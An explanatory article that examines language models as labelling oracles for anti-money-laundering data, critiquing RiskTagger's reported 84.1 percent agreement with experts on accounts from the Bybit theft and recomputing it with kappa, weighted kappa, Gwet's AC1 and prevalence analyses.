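# Language models as labellers of transaction data for AI evaluation, and how to validate their agreement with experts

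## What does it mean to use a language model as a labelling oracle?

A labelling oracle is a source of labels that people treat as correct when they train or grade another system. In anti-money-laundering work, a label is a short verdict on an account or a payment, such as "suspicious" or "not suspicious". Bank investigators and blockchain analysts have traditionally supplied these verdicts, but a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, can now supply them too. It reads an account's transaction records as text and returns a verdict, usually with reasons, far more cheaply than a specialist could. Developers can then treat these verdicts as the correct answers when they train or grade other AI systems, such as the detectors that banks run on their customers' payments.

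Whether that is sensible depends on how good the verdicts are. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *RiskTagger* that their labelling system matched expert judgement 84.1 percent of the time on funds stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Interpreting that figure requires some background, first on oracles and then on laundering.

### Oracles in software testing and machine learning

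The term "test oracle" first appeared in William Howden's 1978 work on software testing. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines it as a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks for leap years. A tester runs the function on 1900 and gets "false". To call that a pass, the tester needs a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year (it is divisible by 100 but not by 400), and that source is the oracle.

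The right outputs are easy to work out for leap years, but for most real programs nobody has a list of them, and producing one by hand takes a lot of work. Testers call this the oracle problem. Barr and colleagues define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. They say nobody can know it except in trivial cases, but it serves as a standard for the oracles people actually have. A practical oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, but in general it cannot be both.

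A language model can write an oracle, such as by turning a program's documentation into checks, or it can be the oracle and judge the output itself. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of such oracles and found that just over half reach their verdicts without any written specification. They advise asking what one could point to if a verdict were challenged. If the verdict rests only on what the model learned in training, one can point only to the model. They also found that researchers mostly check an oracle by how closely it resembles a known oracle, which is what an agreement rate with experts measures, and less often by planting faults and counting how many it catches.

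The word "oracle" is also used in active learning, a method of training with few labels. In the cycle that Settles (2010) describes in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, a program trains on a small labelled set, sends the unlabelled items it is least certain about to an oracle (usually a human annotator), adds the answers to its training set and repeats the process. In a toy example with 400 data points, a classifier reached 70 percent accuracy with 30 labels chosen at random and 90 percent with 30 chosen by uncertainty. The oracle's answers go straight into the training set, and much of the research assumes that they are always right. Settles doubted this even for human experts, who get tired and distracted and find some items hard.

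*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) separates the assumption that each item has a single true label from the assumption that the oracle reports that label without error. Either can fail without the other, because an annotator may mislabel a clear case, and two careful annotators may reasonably disagree on an ambiguous one. Both failures matter for laundering, where "suspicious" is partly a matter of judgement.

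Using a language model as the oracle costs less than using a human annotator but relies on the same assumptions. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) says that model labels often fall short of what real applications need, and combines several models to get results comparable to human annotation. *LAUD* (2025), a framework for training language models on unlabelled data, recommends a person where labels must be precise and a language model where some noise is tolerable.

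### Three uses of a model's labels

How much label noise is tolerable depends on what the labels are for. A bank might have a language model label a hundred thousand past accounts, then train a smaller, faster detector on the result. Wrong labels will make the detector worse, but if the bank keeps a separate, trustworthy test set, it can measure how much worse and decide whether the money saved on labelling was worth it.

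That safeguard disappears when the model's labels are used as the reference labels in a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items with reference labels, and a system's score depends on how well its answers match them. If a reference label wrongly marks a launderer as legitimate, a detector loses a point for flagging the launderer and gains one for repeating the mistake, and the error can't be detected from the score.

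Language models can also grade other systems directly. A developer shows the model a finished output, such as an AI investigator's account of where stolen money went, and asks whether it is right. A model used this way is called a judge. It grades each output as it comes, so there may be no stored answer key for an outsider to inspect.

These uses can easily overlap. The oracle in *LAUD* labels the starting data, answers queries during training and checks a sample of the trained model's predictions. If one language model does all three, it is checking a model trained on its own labels, and any mistakes the two share will count as correct. Lin and colleagues present labelled datasets mainly as material for training detectors and supporting forensic work. A developer who wants to use such labels for grading needs them to meet a higher standard than training requires.

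### What the labels describe

Money laundering is making the proceeds of crime look legitimate, and the usual account has three stages. In placement, the money enters the financial system, for example as cash deposits. In layering, the launderer moves it through enough transactions to hide where it came from and who owns it. The SECP, Pakistan's securities regulator, gives buying and selling stocks, commodities or property as examples. In integration, the money returns to the economy looking lawful. With stolen cryptocurrency, layering often means swapping tokens, moving funds between blockchains through services called bridges, or passing them through mixers, which pool many users' coins to obscure who owns which.

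Banks look for these patterns with automated monitoring. A simple rule might raise an alert whenever a cash deposit exceeds €10,000, an example from the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*. Most rule-based systems produce many alerts with innocent explanations, so an analyst has to look at each one. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for US bank examiners, investigators then research the customer and the activity and recommend whether to report it. A designated person or committee decides whether to close the case or file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. The bank generally has to file within 30 days of detecting the facts that justify a report. That period starts when a review gives the bank reason to find the activity suspicious, which can be later than the alert.

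A US bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they may involve laundering or certain other illegal activity. It does not have to confirm the crime, which is the job of law enforcement, and the examiners' manual describes the decision to file as "an inherently subjective judgment". A bank can therefore properly report an innocent customer. A dataset that treats a filed report as proof of laundering merges two different labels, "suspicious" and "laundering".

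Public blockchains provide a different kind of transaction data. A blockchain is a shared ledger that anyone can read and nobody can alter unnoticed. An address works like an account number with no name attached, and one person can hold thousands. A transfer is an entry that records the sending and receiving addresses, the time, and the type and amount of tokens. A tag is a name somebody has attached to an address, such as "Bybit Exploit 1" on Etherscan, a website that displays the Ethereum blockchain's records. Etherscan lists more than seventy tagged addresses for the Bybit theft.

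Anyone can check the transfers on the ledger, but the tag is a claim from outside it about who controls an address or what it was used for. Lin and colleagues point out that public tags mostly cover the addresses where stolen funds start out and leave the later steps of the laundering unmarked. They built their system to label those later steps.

### Why good labels are scarce

Few transactions involve laundering, so finding examples takes a lot of expert time. Suppose one account in a thousand is involved. An expert who picks accounts at random would need to review about 100,000 of them to find 100 positive examples. At half an hour each, that is 50,000 hours, or nearly thirty years of full-time work.

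Banks avoid this by reviewing mainly the accounts that raise alerts, but their labels then cover mainly what the alert rules already catch. They can also sample accounts below the alert threshold, but the Dutch Banking Association warns that analyst time is scarce, so these samples tend to be small and the estimates uncertain. Analysts also often review the sampled accounts more quickly, for example without contacting the client, and a "not suspicious" label from a quick review is weaker evidence than one from a full investigation.

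Even the full investigation seldom establishes whether the reported activity was criminal. The *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, cites figures that Germany's financial intelligence unit, the office that receives such reports, gave in 2022. Of 337,186 reports, the unit forwarded about 51,700 to law enforcement, and feedback showed that 95 percent of the resulting cases closed without prosecution. If that rate held for everything it forwarded, fewer than one report in a hundred led to a prosecution. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, since prosecutors also drop cases when a crime occurred but there is too little evidence to prove it.

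Decisions not to report leave even less of a record. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, and the banking regulators confirmed that banks need not document a decision not to file a report (FinCEN, 2025). A researcher looking for reliable negative examples may therefore find only the absence of a report. The Dutch Banking Association concludes that "there is no gold standard for labels" in transaction monitoring. Banks use internal escalations, filed reports or closed customer relationships as labels, but a more drastic outcome is not necessarily a more accurate label.

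### Agreement with experts and accuracy against ground truth

An invented example with ten accounts shows how this affects an evaluation. An expert and two language models each decide which accounts are suspicious. Police later seize the launderers' ledger, which settles which accounts they used. The ledger provides the ground truth, which here means facts that do not depend on any labeller's or expert's judgement.

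| Account | Ledger | Expert | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laundering | suspicious | suspicious | suspicious |
| 2 | laundering | suspicious | suspicious | clear |
| 3 | laundering | clear | suspicious | clear |
| 4 | innocent | suspicious | clear | suspicious |
| 5 | innocent | clear | clear | suspicious |
| 6 to 10 | innocent | clear | clear | clear |

Before the seizure, an evaluator has only the expert's labels to compare with. The standard tool is a confusion matrix, which counts the four ways in which a model's label can meet a reference label. Both models produce the same one:

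| | Expert: suspicious | Expert: clear |
|---|---|---|
| Model: suspicious | 2 (true positives) | 1 (false positive) |
| Model: clear | 1 (false negative) | 6 (true negatives) |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two labels match, here (2 + 6) / 10, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of the model's "suspicious" labels that match the reference, 2 out of 3. Recall is the share of the reference's positives that the model finds, also 2 out of 3. Prevalence is the share of positives among all items, 3 out of 10. It affects how to read percent agreement, because a model that cleared every account would still agree with the expert on 7 of the 10 without finding any of the suspicious ones. A statistic called kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance.

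Precision and recall are only as reliable as the reference they are measured against. Barr and colleagues call 100 percent precision against ground truth "soundness" and 100 percent recall "completeness". Banks seldom have ground truth, but they can measure how many of their earlier reports a new model recovers. The Dutch Banking Association calls this "partial recall" because nobody knows what the earlier system missed.

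The two models' scores diverge once the ledger is available. Model A was right about all ten accounts. It had lost points on accounts 3 and 4 because the expert was wrong about them. Model B was right about only six accounts, and its precision and recall both fall to one in three. It made the same mistakes as the expert on accounts 3 and 4, and was wrong about two more.

When there are only two possible labels, the model's agreement with the expert, *a*, and the expert's accuracy against ground truth, *e*, set limits on the model's own accuracy. The model is wrong wherever it agrees with a mistaken expert or disagrees with a correct one. Its accuracy is lowest, at *a* + *e* − 1, when all its disagreements fall on items the expert labelled correctly. It is highest, at 1 − |*a* − *e*|, when its disagreements overlap as much as possible with the expert's mistakes. If *a* and *e* are both 80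 percent, the model's accuracy can be anywhere from 60 to 100 percent, and the two invented models are at the two ends of that range.

Labelling more accounts in the same way would give a more precise estimate of *a* but barely narrow the range. Narrowing the range requires some evidence of where the expert goes wrong, which for laundering means finding cases where something like the ledger exists.

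## Where does the 84 percent figure come from?

Lin and colleagues calculated the 84.1 percent figure using data from a single theft. RiskTagger and two of the paper's own authors rated the same 113 blockchain accounts, and the system's ratings matched the authors' on 95 of them. How informative this figure is depends on how RiskTagger reaches its ratings and how the authors set up the comparison.

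### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether and related tokens from Bybit. Two days earlier, they had broken into the servers of Safe{Wallet}, the software Bybit used to approve payments from its reserves, and altered the code of its web page. When Bybit's staff signed what looked like a normal transaction, they gave the hackers control of the contract that held the funds. The *2025 Blockchain Security and AML Annual Report* from SlowMist, a blockchain security company, lists the loss as more than $1.46 billion and attributes the theft to a group probably linked to North Korea. The FBI attributes it to Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers.

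Lin and colleagues chose this case because it was the largest known cryptocurrency theft and because the thieves laundered the money in typical ways, including token swaps and bridges. Etherscan's seventy-odd tags also provided some outside labels for the case.

### How RiskTagger rates an account

RiskTagger starts from written accounts of a theft, such as news articles and PDF reports. A language model reads them and fills in a form with the blockchain the attackers hit, how they got in, the attackers' and victim's addresses, and the tokens taken. The trace starts from the attackers' addresses. Two authors checked eight fields of the form for the Bybit theft against the reports and found no errors.

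A crawler called BlockchainSpider then downloads the transfers into and out of each address. A second tool, Connector, detects deposits into bridges and searches for the matching withdrawals on the other blockchain, so that the trace can continue there.

The raw records are long tables, and much of their content has little to do with laundering, so a module called the translator shortens them. It ranks an address's transactions by value and recency, keeps a limited number, and adds summary statistics such as the number of incoming and outgoing transfers. It writes the result in JSON, a text format with named fields that a language model can read easily.

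The language model then judges the address. Lin and colleagues used Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, without training it for the task. Their prompt casts the model as a blockchain security analyst and lists four kinds of warning sign:

- Transaction patterns, such as bursts of large transfers, round amounts, or amounts just under a reporting limit.
- Fund flows, mainly money that pools from many addresses and quickly leaves again.
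- Associated addresses, meaning links to mixers, darknet markets, sanctioned parties or addresses with almost no history.
- Timing, such as large transfers between 2 and 4 a.m. or a jump from 3 transactions a day to 50.

These four are based on the red-flag indicators of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. The model works through them in writing, cites transactions as evidence, and rates its suspicion as High, Medium, Low or None. The prompt does not define those levels and has no rule for how many signs, or how strong, make an account High rather than Medium.

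The paper includes one complete rating. The account had received 10,000 tokens, nearly all in one transfer, and passed them on in two transfers of exactly 5,000 to a single address. The model rated it High because the amounts were round and the tokens left quickly. That seems reasonable, but at least one supporting detail is wrong. The model described the incoming transfers as spread over about 24 hours, when the two times it gave are 36 hours apart.

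To try to catch such problems, RiskTagger uses a second prompt that has the model check its first answer for skipped categories, vague evidence, conflicting facts and bias towards its initial suspicion. The same model does both jobs, so it may well miss the same thing twice. Lin and colleagues plan to use different models for the two jobs.

RiskTagger then traces outward only from accounts rated High. It collects the addresses they dealt with, removes duplicates and loops, puts the recent and high-value ones first, and repeats the whole process on them. Some restriction is necessary because each address can lead to dozens more, and the search would soon become too large to run. In the Bybit case, it stopped after 20 layers.

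A final module writes up the results for auditors. Lin and colleagues gave this write-up a coverage score of 90 percent. Coverage measures how many of the facts on the original form appear in the write-up, not whether the ratings are correct.

### The comparison with experts

The trace produced 1,246 suspected laundering accounts, of which RiskTagger rated 221 High, 284 Medium and 741 Low. The dataset also contains 1,000 normal accounts as controls. To test the ratings, Lin and colleagues drew a random 5 percent from each of these four groups, 113 accounts in total.

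Two authors, both with expertise in blockchain security, then rated the 113 accounts independently. They studied each account's transfers and followed the money forwards and backwards, except that any account Etherscan had tagged as part of the Bybit hack automatically got a High.

| | Experts: High | Experts: Medium | Experts: Low | Experts: None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskTagger: High | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
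| RiskTagger: Medium | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| RiskTagger: Low | 0 | 5 | 33 | 0 |
| RiskTagger: None | 0 | 0 | 5 | 45 |

The matches are on the diagonal. They add up to 10 + 7 + 33 + 45 = 95, and 95 out of 113 is 84.1 percent.

### Where RiskTagger and the experts disagreed

In 17 of the 18 mismatches, RiskTagger's rating was exactly one level below the experts'. In the other, RiskTagger rated an account High and the experts rated it None. The account belonged to Bybit itself and had exchanged frequent large transfers with high-risk accounts. RiskTagger had no list of exchange addresses that would have explained these transfers, and the RiskTagger paper suggests adding one.

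The largest group of mismatches was seven accounts that RiskTagger rated Medium and the experts rated High. These accounts moved money in bursts or through several layers, but along only one laundering path, and the authors attribute the lower rating to caution. The experts rated another five accounts Medium, but RiskTagger rated them Low. Their transfers were structured but infrequent, and RiskTagger missed their connection to the main laundering paths.

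RiskTagger rated the last five None, but the experts rated them Low because they had made tiny or zero-value transfers directly with addresses tagged as belonging to the Bybit thieves. Lin and colleagues count these five as laundering that the system missed.

The experts may have been wrong about the five Bybit accounts. Anyone can send a tiny amount to a famous thief's address, and a zero-value transfer moves no stolen money. Some such transfers are part of a separate scam called address poisoning, in which a fraudster plants a look-alike address in someone's transaction history and hopes they will copy it by mistake. *ABF-Bench* (Yu, Geng and Knottenbelt, 2026), a test of how well AI agents trace stolen funds, includes address poisoning among the problems an agent has to handle. In *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent traced 24 cryptocurrency incidents and, in two of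 them, left out some transfers because they had zero value or an uncertain link to the stolen money. If the five accounts belonged to outsiders sending tiny or zero-value transfers, the experts mislabelled them, but checking this would require the direction and size of each transfer, which Lin and colleagues do not give.

The experts and the model may also have worked from different information. The experts followed whole paths and could see which counterparties Etherscan had tagged. In the published example, the model's input listed counterparties as numbered placeholders without labels. It also included only a selection of each account's transactions, ranked partly by value, so the translator would tend to drop a tiny transfer to a tagged thief. Some mismatches may therefore reflect missing data more than poor reasoning.

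Lin and colleagues propose to fix this by giving the system outside labels, including Etherscan's. That would probably help, but it would make the agreement rate harder to interpret. If the model and the experts both rely on the same outside labels, they will agree more often even where those labels are wrong.

### Problems with the design

The two experts were also authors of the paper, so they were grading their own system. Their labels may still be right, but many of these accounts could reasonably be rated either way, and people who hope for a match may lean towards one without noticing. Lin and colleagues do not say whether the two had seen RiskTagger's ratings or written reasons before choosing their own ratings. Having outside investigators rate the 113 accounts from the transactions alone would have avoided this problem without much work.

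It is also unclear how Lin and colleagues combined the two experts' ratings. They say they used a majority vote, but two people can only produce a majority when they agree. When two authors disagreed about the clues extracted from news reports, a third broke the tie. The paper mentions no third person for the risk ratings, so we don't know how Lin and colleagues handled accounts on which the experts disagreed.

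The two experts worked independently, but the paper doesn't report how often they gave the same rating. Without that number, the 84.1 percent is hard to interpret. If the experts matched each other on 85 percent of accounts, RiskTagger would be about as consistent with them as they were with each other, but if they matched on 99 percent, it would be clearly worse than a second expert. The paper describes laundering judgements as contextual and subjective, which makes the lower figure easier to believe, but that is a guess.

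The Etherscan rule is defensible, since a tag can carry information that an annotator could not work out from transfers alone. But it means the reference labels come from two sources. The experts' High column contains 17 accounts, and Lin and colleagues do not report how many are there because of a tag. For the tagged accounts, RiskTagger was compared with Etherscan's tag rather than with an expert's judgement.

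A similar doubt applies to the 50 controls among the 113 accounts. The table presents them as accounts that RiskTagger rated None, but *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the code Lin and colleagues released discards an account when the model answers "no suspicion". The language model may therefore not have produced those 50 ratings.

All of this concerns one theft, and thefts differ a lot. In the 24 incidents that Fu and colleagues assembled, the share of recorded transfers labelled as laundering ranges from 0.7 percent to 90 percent. A system may do much better or worse on one mixture of stolen and ordinary money than on another. The Bybit theft is also unusually famous, so the training data of a model trained after February 2025 may include reports of it and the addresses involved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their benchmark,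 which also uses a single public incident. Testing RiskTagger on several smaller and more recent thefts would address both concerns.

### The accounts RiskTagger never reached

For anyone who wants a complete set of labels, I would expect the biggest gap to be in the sampling.

The authors drew all 113 accounts from the 2,246 already in their dataset, so a laundering account that the trace missed could not count as an error.

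The trace probably missed some. RiskTagger expands only from accounts it rates High, and the experts thought that seven of the 14 sampled Medium accounts should have been High. The trace would have stopped at those seven. Yu and colleagues make the general point that an uninspected branch "silently truncates everything downstream of it". If the sample is typical, the trace wrongly stopped at about 140 of the 284 Medium accounts, but 14 is a small sample, and the trace may have reached some of the accounts beyond them by other paths.

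RiskTagger can also trace funds only on Ethereum and blockchains built to the same technical standard, which excludes Bitcoin. In one laundering path that Lin and colleagues reconstruct, an account sends its funds through a bridge called THORChain and converts part of them into bitcoin, which the system could not trace any further.

Fu and colleagues' Bybit data covers 14 days and contains 58,790 addresses and 199,518 transfers labelled as laundering. Many of those addresses are bystanders, and the labels come from earlier tracing studies, so they aren't ground truth either. Still, for RiskTagger's 1,246 suspected accounts to cover all of those transfers, each would have to be involved in at least 160 of them on average. Some accounts are involved in that many, but it seems more likely that RiskTagger found only part of the network.

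Lin and colleagues could have made a rough first estimate of recall by counting how many of the seventy-odd Etherscan-tagged addresses the trace reached without being given them at the start. They could have done the same with Bybit's published list of addresses connected with the hack. Neither list is complete, but the 113-account sample cannot provide any estimate of recall.

### The 2026 revision

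Lin and colleagues revised the paper in 2026, adding an author and changing the title to *RISKTAGGER: Evidence-Guided LLM Agent for Post-Incident Forensic Analysis of Money Laundering in Web3*. The original title described the system as an agent for "automatic annotation", so the emphasis seems to have moved from producing labels to helping investigators after a theft.

The revision appears to keep the basic method. Fu and colleagues, who cite the revision, describe a system that extracts clues from public incident reports and then expands the trace step by step using evidence from the ledger, which matches the 2025 design. Yu and colleagues also cite the revision, but neither group mentions which thefts it covers or repeats the 84.1 percent figure, so it is unclear from their descriptions whether that figure still stands. Until someone checks the revised text, the figure should be cited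 as a result of the October 2025 version, obtained with Qwen3-Max on the Bybit theft alone.

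## What does 84 percent agreement show?

The 84.1 percent figure is 95 matches out of 113 accounts, all weighted equally. A match on an obviously innocent account counts as much as a match on a launderer, and rating Bybit's own account High counts as no worse than an error of one level. Other statistics use more of the information in the table of ratings. The RiskTagger paper gives only the percentage, so the other statistics below are new calculations from its table.

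### The margin of error

Lin and colleagues drew their 113 accounts at random from 2,246, and another draw would have given a slightly different number of matches. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the rate for the whole dataset in 95 percent of repeated samples. For 95 matches out of 113, Wilson's standard formula gives a range of about 76 to 90 percent.

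The 84 percent figure needs an interval because Lin and colleagues use those 113 accounts to judge the labels on the other 2,133. McHugh, whose 2012 article on kappa is a common reference in medical research, says that percent agreement is a direct measure and has little need of an interval, but that is true only for someone interested in just the 113 accounts. The interval covers only the uncertainty from which accounts happened to be sampled. Mistakes by the experts, or differences between this theft and the next one, would add to it.

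The percentage also depends on how many normal accounts Lin and colleagues put in the dataset as controls. RiskTagger matched the experts on 45 of the 50 controls (90 percent) but on only 50 of the 63 suspected accounts (79 percent). If its match rate on each group had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 79 percent with no controls and about 89 percent with 10,000 controls in the dataset instead of 1,000.

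### Agreement by chance

Two labellers will sometimes agree by chance, especially if both use the same rating most of the time. Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this.

Imagine writing RiskTagger's 113 ratings on cards, shuffling them and dealing one to each account. The ratings would now have nothing to do with the accounts, but some would still match the experts'. RiskTagger rated 11 accounts High and the experts rated 17 High, so shuffling would produce 11 × 17 / 113, or about 1.7, matches on High. The same sum for each rating gives the last column:

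| Rating | RiskTagger's total | Experts' total | Actual matches | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 11 | 17 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Medium | 14 | 12 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Low | 38 | 38 | 33 | 12.8 |
| None | 50 | 46 | 45 | 20.4 |
| All | 113 | 113 | 95 | 36.3 |

Chance alone would therefore produce about 36 matches, which is 32 percent of the accounts. Kappa is the actual agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

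kappa = (0.841 − 0.321) / (1 − 0.321) = 0.77

We would expect 36 accounts to match by chance. RiskTagger could exceed that by at most 77 matches, and it exceeded it by 59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than shuffling, and a negative value means agreement worse than shuffling.

So chance explains only a modest part of the 84 percent. Without the controls, however, kappa falls to 0.65. That could be the fairer figure for the language model, since it may never have rated the controls.

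### Partial credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa counts every mismatch as equally serious, even though Medium is closer to High than None is. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, conclude that weighted kappa is the appropriate statistic for ordered ratings like these.

Weighted kappa penalises each mismatch according to its size. With linear weights, a rating one level out gets one penalty point and a rating three levels out gets three. RiskTagger had 17 mismatches of one level and one of three levels, totalling 20 points. Shuffled ratings would average about 121 points, so weighted kappa is 1 − 20/121, or 0.83.

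Quadratic weights square the distance, so the three-level mismatch on the Bybit account counts as nine points. RiskTagger's total is then 26 points, against 234 expected by chance, and kappa rises to 0.89. The Bybit account alone makes up more than a third of those 26 points.

The same ratings have now produced kappas of 0.77, 0.83 and 0.89, and choosing among them means deciding how serious a near miss is. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, favour weighted coefficients for many labelling tasks but warn that they are harder to interpret. Another problem for RiskTagger is that the weights penalise rating a High account Medium and rating a Low account None equally, even though only the first mistake ends the trace early.

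### The accounts that experts rated High

The experts rated 17 of the sampled accounts High, the most serious category, and RiskTagger rated 10 of those High as well, a recall of 59 percent. With so few accounts, the interval is wide, from about 36 to 78 percent. Recall was also low for Medium accounts, at 7 out of 12. Overall agreement is much higher because the experts rated 84 of the 113 accounts Low or None, and RiskTagger matched them on 78 of those.

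RiskTagger's High ratings were more dependable, since the experts agreed with 10 of the 11. On this evidence, a High rating is probably correct, but RiskTagger gives a lower rating to many accounts that should be rated High.

RiskTagger's rating was also below the experts' in 17 of the 18 mismatches. If mismatches were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 7,000 samples. This slightly overstates the evidence for a bias, because None is the lowest rating, so the five mismatched controls could only have been too low. But 12 of the other 13 mismatches were also too low, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 300 samples. RiskTagger is therefore biased towards lower ratings, at least compared with these two experts.

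Kappa would be the same if RiskTagger and the experts swapped ratings on every account, so it can't show the direction of a bias. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, test for bias separately by comparing how often each observer uses each category. In their main example, two neurologists reviewed the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg for multiple sclerosis. The Winnipeg neurologist called 84 cases certain, and the neurologist from New Orleans called 44 certain.

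Comparing totals works less well for RiskTagger. It and the experts each rated 38 accounts Low, even though RiskTagger rated five of the experts' Low accounts as None and five of their Medium accounts as Low. The individual mismatches show its bias toward lower ratings more clearly.

A consistent bias is easier to correct than random error. A user could treat RiskTagger's Medium ratings as serious too. In the sample, that means reviewing 25 accounts instead of 11, including all 17 that the experts rated High. The drawback is that the user would also review eight accounts that the experts rated lower, seven of them Medium.

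Many evaluations need a yes-or-no label, so somebody has to decide which ratings count as "suspicious". That decision changes the results considerably:

| Ratings that count as suspicious | Agreement | Kappa | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High only | 93 percent | 0.68 | 10 of 17 (59 percent) |
| High and Medium | 95 percent | 0.85 | 24 of 29 (83 percent) |
| High, Medium and Low | 95 percent | 0.89 | 62 of 67 (93 percent) |

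Reducing the ratings to High or not High raises agreement from 84 to 93 percent, because mismatches among the three lower ratings no longer count. But kappa falls from 0.77 to 0.68, since most accounts now have the same label and chance agreement rises from 32 to 78 percent. A labeller that never used High would agree with the experts on 85 percent of the accounts.

### What happens when launderers are rare

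The experts rated about 15 percent of the sampled accounts High, but Lin and colleagues describe suspicious accounts as "exceedingly rare" on blockchains generally. That difference greatly affects how useful the labels are.

Suppose someone used RiskTagger's High rating to label 100,000 accounts from a wider population. Suppose also that the experts' High accounts are the real launderers, and that RiskTagger performs as it did in the sample. It finds 59 percent of the launderers and wrongly flags 1 in 96 of everyone else. The table shows the result at three levels of prevalence:

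| Prevalence | Launderers found | Others wrongly flagged | Precision | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 8,824 | 885 | 91 percent | 92.9 percent | 0.68 |
| 1 percent | 588 | 1,031 | 36 percent | 98.6 percent | 0.44 |
| 0.1 percent | 59 | 1,041 | 5 percent | 98.9 percent | 0.10 |

The labeller is equally good at telling launderers from innocent accounts in every row. Precision falls because there are more innocent accounts to flag by mistake and fewer launderers to find. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, about 19 of every 20 flagged accounts are innocent, yet agreement is higher than it was in the sample. A labeller that never flagged anyone would have even higher agreement, at 99.9 percent, but would find no launderers.

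These precision figures are rough, because the false-positive rate depends on one account. The interval for 1 in 96 runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 percent. At 1 percent prevalence, with recall held at 59 percent, precision could be anywhere from about 10 to 76 percent. The false-positive rate may also be too low, because the 50 controls entered the sample as accounts rated None and so could not have been false positives. Among the suspected accounts alone, the rate was 1 in 46. But most accounts in a wider population have no contact with stolen funds and might be easier to clear. A much larger sample of ordinary accounts would settle the question.

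### Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect with language models as annotators. Three small open models labelled thousands of medical chatbot answers. One label recorded whether an answer suggested a resource such as a lab test or a specialist referral. All three models nearly always chose "no", so each pair agreed on 96 to 98 percent of the answers. But kappa was 0.000 for two of the pairs and 0.375 for the third, because the models rarely agreed about which answers to label "yes".

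On another label, whether the answer advised managing symptoms at home, two of the models agreed on only 79 percent of the answers but had a kappa of 0.48. Ranking the labels by percent agreement would have put them in the wrong order. Across all the comparisons, Liu and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.118, and they recommend publishing such figures whenever models annotate data.

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to this pattern in 1990, and statisticians now call it the kappa paradox. *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* explains that it arises from the totals in a two-by-two table. When nearly every item falls in one category, the agreement expected by chance is close to 100 percent, so even a few mismatches can bring the observed agreement down to that level.

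A difference between two raters' totals can also raise kappa. Suppose two experts each rate 100 accounts and agree on 60 of them. If one marks 60 as suspicious and the other marks 70, kappa is 0.13. If the other marks only 30, kappa rises to 0.26, even though the experts still agree on 60 accounts and differ more about how many are suspicious. RiskTagger's totals are close enough to the experts' that this hardly affects its kappa.

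### Gwet's AC1

Some statisticians regard the paradox as a defect. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters label 125 people plus or minus. They both choose plus for 118 people and differ on the other seven. Agreement is 94.4 percent, but kappa is slightly below zero.

Gwet argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement because it treats every rating as a possible guess. Two raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and competent raters don't guess often. Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, the estimate is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of items that the raters put in one of the categories. It peaks at 50 percent when the raters use both categories equally, as they would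 if they were only guessing. It falls towards zero when nearly everything goes in one category, because Gwet reasons that guessers would have spread their answers out.

AC1 for the 125 people is 0.94. RiskTagger's AC1 is 0.79 on the four ratings, close to its kappa. When only High counts as suspicious, its AC1 is 0.91 and its kappa is 0.68.

Gwet tested kappa and AC1 in a simulation where 95 percent of people had a trait and each rater guessed 5 percent of the time. Kappa came out about 32 to 39 percent too low on average, and AC1 was less than 1 percent too low. But the simulation assumed that raters were always right when they weren't guessing. RiskTagger's mistakes look different, since it seems to underrate particular kinds of account for consistent reasons.

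*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 or a similar measure when one outcome makes up more than 60 percent of cases. That is reasonable advice for checking whether two doctors generally give patients the same diagnosis, but poor advice for finding launderers. In Gwet's example, AC1 is 0.94 even though the raters never agreed on a minus. If minus meant "launderer", the two labellers would have flagged seven accounts between them, with none in common.

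At 0.1 percent prevalence, the labeller that never flags anyone has an AC1 of 0.999 and a kappa of 0. Kappa is low in these cases because the labels contain little evidence that anyone can recognise the rare category, and an evaluator needs to know that. Recall and precision for that category would be more informative than either statistic.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, where researchers sort texts into categories. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha estimates chance disagreement from all labellers' pooled ratings, whereas kappa keeps each labeller's totals separate. Alpha also works with any number of labellers and with missing ratings, so it suits a project where a changing group of experts each label some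 of the accounts.

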